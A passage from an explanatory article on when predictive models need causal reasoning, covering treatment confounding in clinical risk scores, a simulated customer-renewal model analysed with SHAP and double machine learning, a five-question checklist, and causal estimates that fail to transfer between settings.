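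Developers sometimes try to avoid this difficulty by training a model only on untreated people. In the example, that puts the risk without medication at 8% instead of 11%, because the untreated people are healthier. Training only on treated people causes a similar problem. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 prediction studies on a treatment that takes over the work of a patient's heart or lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received the treatment, although 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

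Ignoring treatment can make people look safer than they are. British doctors use QRISK3, which predicts the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, to decide who should take statins. Its developers didn't account for some people in the data starting statins during those ten years. *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) explains that if a treatment works, a risk calculated this way is lower than the risk without it. A patient may therefore appear not to need statins partly because similar patients took them.

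Stating the treatment also protects a model against changes in how often people receive it. If every doctor in the example started prescribing the medication, the true risk would fall to 8%. A model that ignored medication would still predict 9.5%, while a model that stated the treatment would still be correct for treated patients. Liu and colleagues mention the same problem in American courts, where bail reforms and services for defendants can lower the risk of rearrest. A score trained on earlier data then overestimates the risk, an error that two legal researchers have called a "zombie prediction".

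### Would more bugs keep customers?

The medication in the New Zealand model was an input that someone could change, and many predictive models used in business have several such inputs. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and other Microsoft researchers, shows what happens if managers treat such a model as advice. The researchers simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription product and trained an XGBoost model on eight inputs to predict who would renew. They then used SHAP, a tool that calculates how much each input raises or lowers a prediction. The most important inputs were the customer's discount, the money spent on advertising to them, and the number of bugs they had reported.

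Because the researchers had written the simulation, they could compare the model's patterns with the true effects.

| Input | Pattern in the model | True effect on renewal | Reason for the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None | People who need the product use it more and report more bugs |
| Discount | Bigger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive | Sales staff offer bigger discounts to less interested customers |
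| Advertising | More spending, more renewals | None | Spending follows usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive | It is unrelated to the other inputs and to hidden causes |

All four patterns help to predict renewals, so the finance department can use the model to estimate next year's revenue. But adding bugs would not raise renewals, since encountering a bug makes a customer less likely to renew. The advertising result is more dangerous because it looks reasonable, and a company could spend a lot on extra advertising before discovering that it made no difference.

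Acting on the model's patterns can also make its forecasts less accurate. At present, a large discount is a sign that a salesperson found the customer uninterested. If managers abolish discounts to raise renewals, the model will predict that customers are keen because they have no discount, although many of them are as uninterested as before.

Causal methods can correct the advertising result because the company has records of the confounders (usage and upgrades). Dillon and colleagues use double machine learning, which has three steps.

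1. Predict each customer's advertising spending from the confounders.
2. Predict renewal from the same confounders.
3. Test whether customers who received more advertising than predicted also renewed more often than predicted.

Suppose the company would normally spend $15 on advertising to a customer with a certain level of usage but spent $18. If advertising works, customers like this one should renew slightly more often than their usage suggests. The researchers found no evidence that they did (p = 0.85), which is correct because advertising has no effect in this simulation. The same method can't correct the results for discounts or bug reports, because both are confounded by how much the customer needs the product, and the company has no record of that. The company could measure the effect of discounts by offering them at random for a while.

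### Five questions to ask before using a model

These questions help to decide whether a prediction is enough. Their order matters because the first determines what to estimate, and the others concern whether that estimate will hold.

1. **Does the action change the outcome?** If it doesn't, a prediction is enough. If its effect is known and nearly the same for everyone, the user needs only the risk without the action. Otherwise, the user needs the risk under each option.
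2. **Are the cases of use sampled from the training source?** If they are, the user doesn't have to know why the pattern holds. But sampling can't supply outcomes under a treatment that nobody received. A perfectly random sample of hospital patients still contains no evidence about home care.
3. **Which mechanisms may differ, and by how much?** A symptom can be worth keeping if the likely change is too small to reach the break-even point, and anchor regression can guard against larger versions of differences already in the data. If a large change of a new kind is likely, the user should rely on mechanisms that it won't affect.
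4. **Can the people affected respond?** If they can, the user needs evidence of how they behave once the model is in use, since old records can't provide it.
5. **Will the user later see outcomes that the model's use has not affected?** If so, mistakes will come to light and the user can correct them. If not, the user has to arrange for some random exceptions or have stronger evidence before starting.

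The table applies the questions to five cases.

| Question | Document audits | Mushroom identification | Traffic forecasts | Pneumonia triage | Monetary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the action change the outcome? | No, an audit only finds the error | No, picking a mushroom doesn't change its toxicity | Yes, if many drivers follow the advice | Yes | Yes |
| Are cases sampled from the training source? | Yes, within one archive | No, the data cover only 23 species | No, future journeys can't be sampled | No, the data exclude home care | No, the future may bring a new rule |
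| What may differ? | Nothing in the archive, but next year's forms may | The link between appearance and toxins | Roads and drivers' habits | The care each patient receives | What people expect |
| Can people respond? | Not in documents already written | No | Yes | Yes, doctors act on the score | Yes |
| Will unaffected outcomes appear later? | Yes, from further random audits | Yes, from laboratory tests | Only if the app varies its advice at random | No, only outcomes under the chosen care | No, the whole economy is under one policy |
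| Method | Ordinary prediction | Prediction for the species covered, expert identification for others | A forecast that includes drivers' response | Risk at home and in hospital, from a trial if possible | A causal model of expectations, or evidence from past surprises |

Whether a prediction is enough sometimes depends on the scale or period of use. A navigation app with very few users can forecast traffic in the ordinary way. A tax authority can't rely on random sampling once it applies its audit model to next year's forms.

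Mushroom identification is an umbrella problem in Kleinberg and colleagues' sense, because eating a mushroom doesn't change whether it is poisonous. But the model can still make a fatal mistake on a species outside its training data. A user can apply their distinction to decide whether to estimate a causal effect, but it doesn't cover whether a prediction will hold for a new species.

### When a causal estimate doesn't travel either

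A causal estimate can also be correct in one place and wrong in another. In the blood pressure example, half the people had a history of high blood pressure. At a clinic where 80% do, the risk without medication is 0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 6% = 14%, so the original 11% is too low there, even though it came from a correct causal analysis. The medication's benefit is still 3 percentage points because it is the same for people with and without that history. If it differed between the two groups, the average benefit would change too, as it did with the text-message reminders.

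Treatments with the same name may also differ between places. American courts can order supervised release, which lets defendants await trial outside jail under certain conditions. Liu and colleagues report that in Cook County, which includes Chicago, supervised release means electronic monitoring, while a pilot programme in Queens, New York, offered counsellors and social services. Closer surveillance can cause people to break the conditions of release more often, while services may help some of them. An estimate from Queens is therefore weak evidence about Cook County, even if it comes from a randomised trial.

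The effect of home treatment for pneumonia varies in a similar way. Cooper and colleagues note that it matters whether a patient has relatives who can help. A trial in a town where most patients live with their families may give a result that is much too optimistic for people who live alone.

An estimate from a small experiment can fail when the action it tested becomes common. Suppose an app sends 100 randomly chosen drivers down a side road and finds that they save ten minutes. That is a sound estimate of the effect on those drivers. But if the app then sends 5,000 drivers the same way, the side road will be blocked and nobody will save time. The experiment measured the effect of diverting a driver while almost everyone else stayed on the main road.

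Decision-makers may also ignore the estimate. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which a randomly chosen group of caseworkers received a tool that suggested the best programme for each unemployed person. The tool based its suggestions on estimated treatment effects, the kind of causal estimate the decision needs, but the caseworkers largely disregarded the suggestions.
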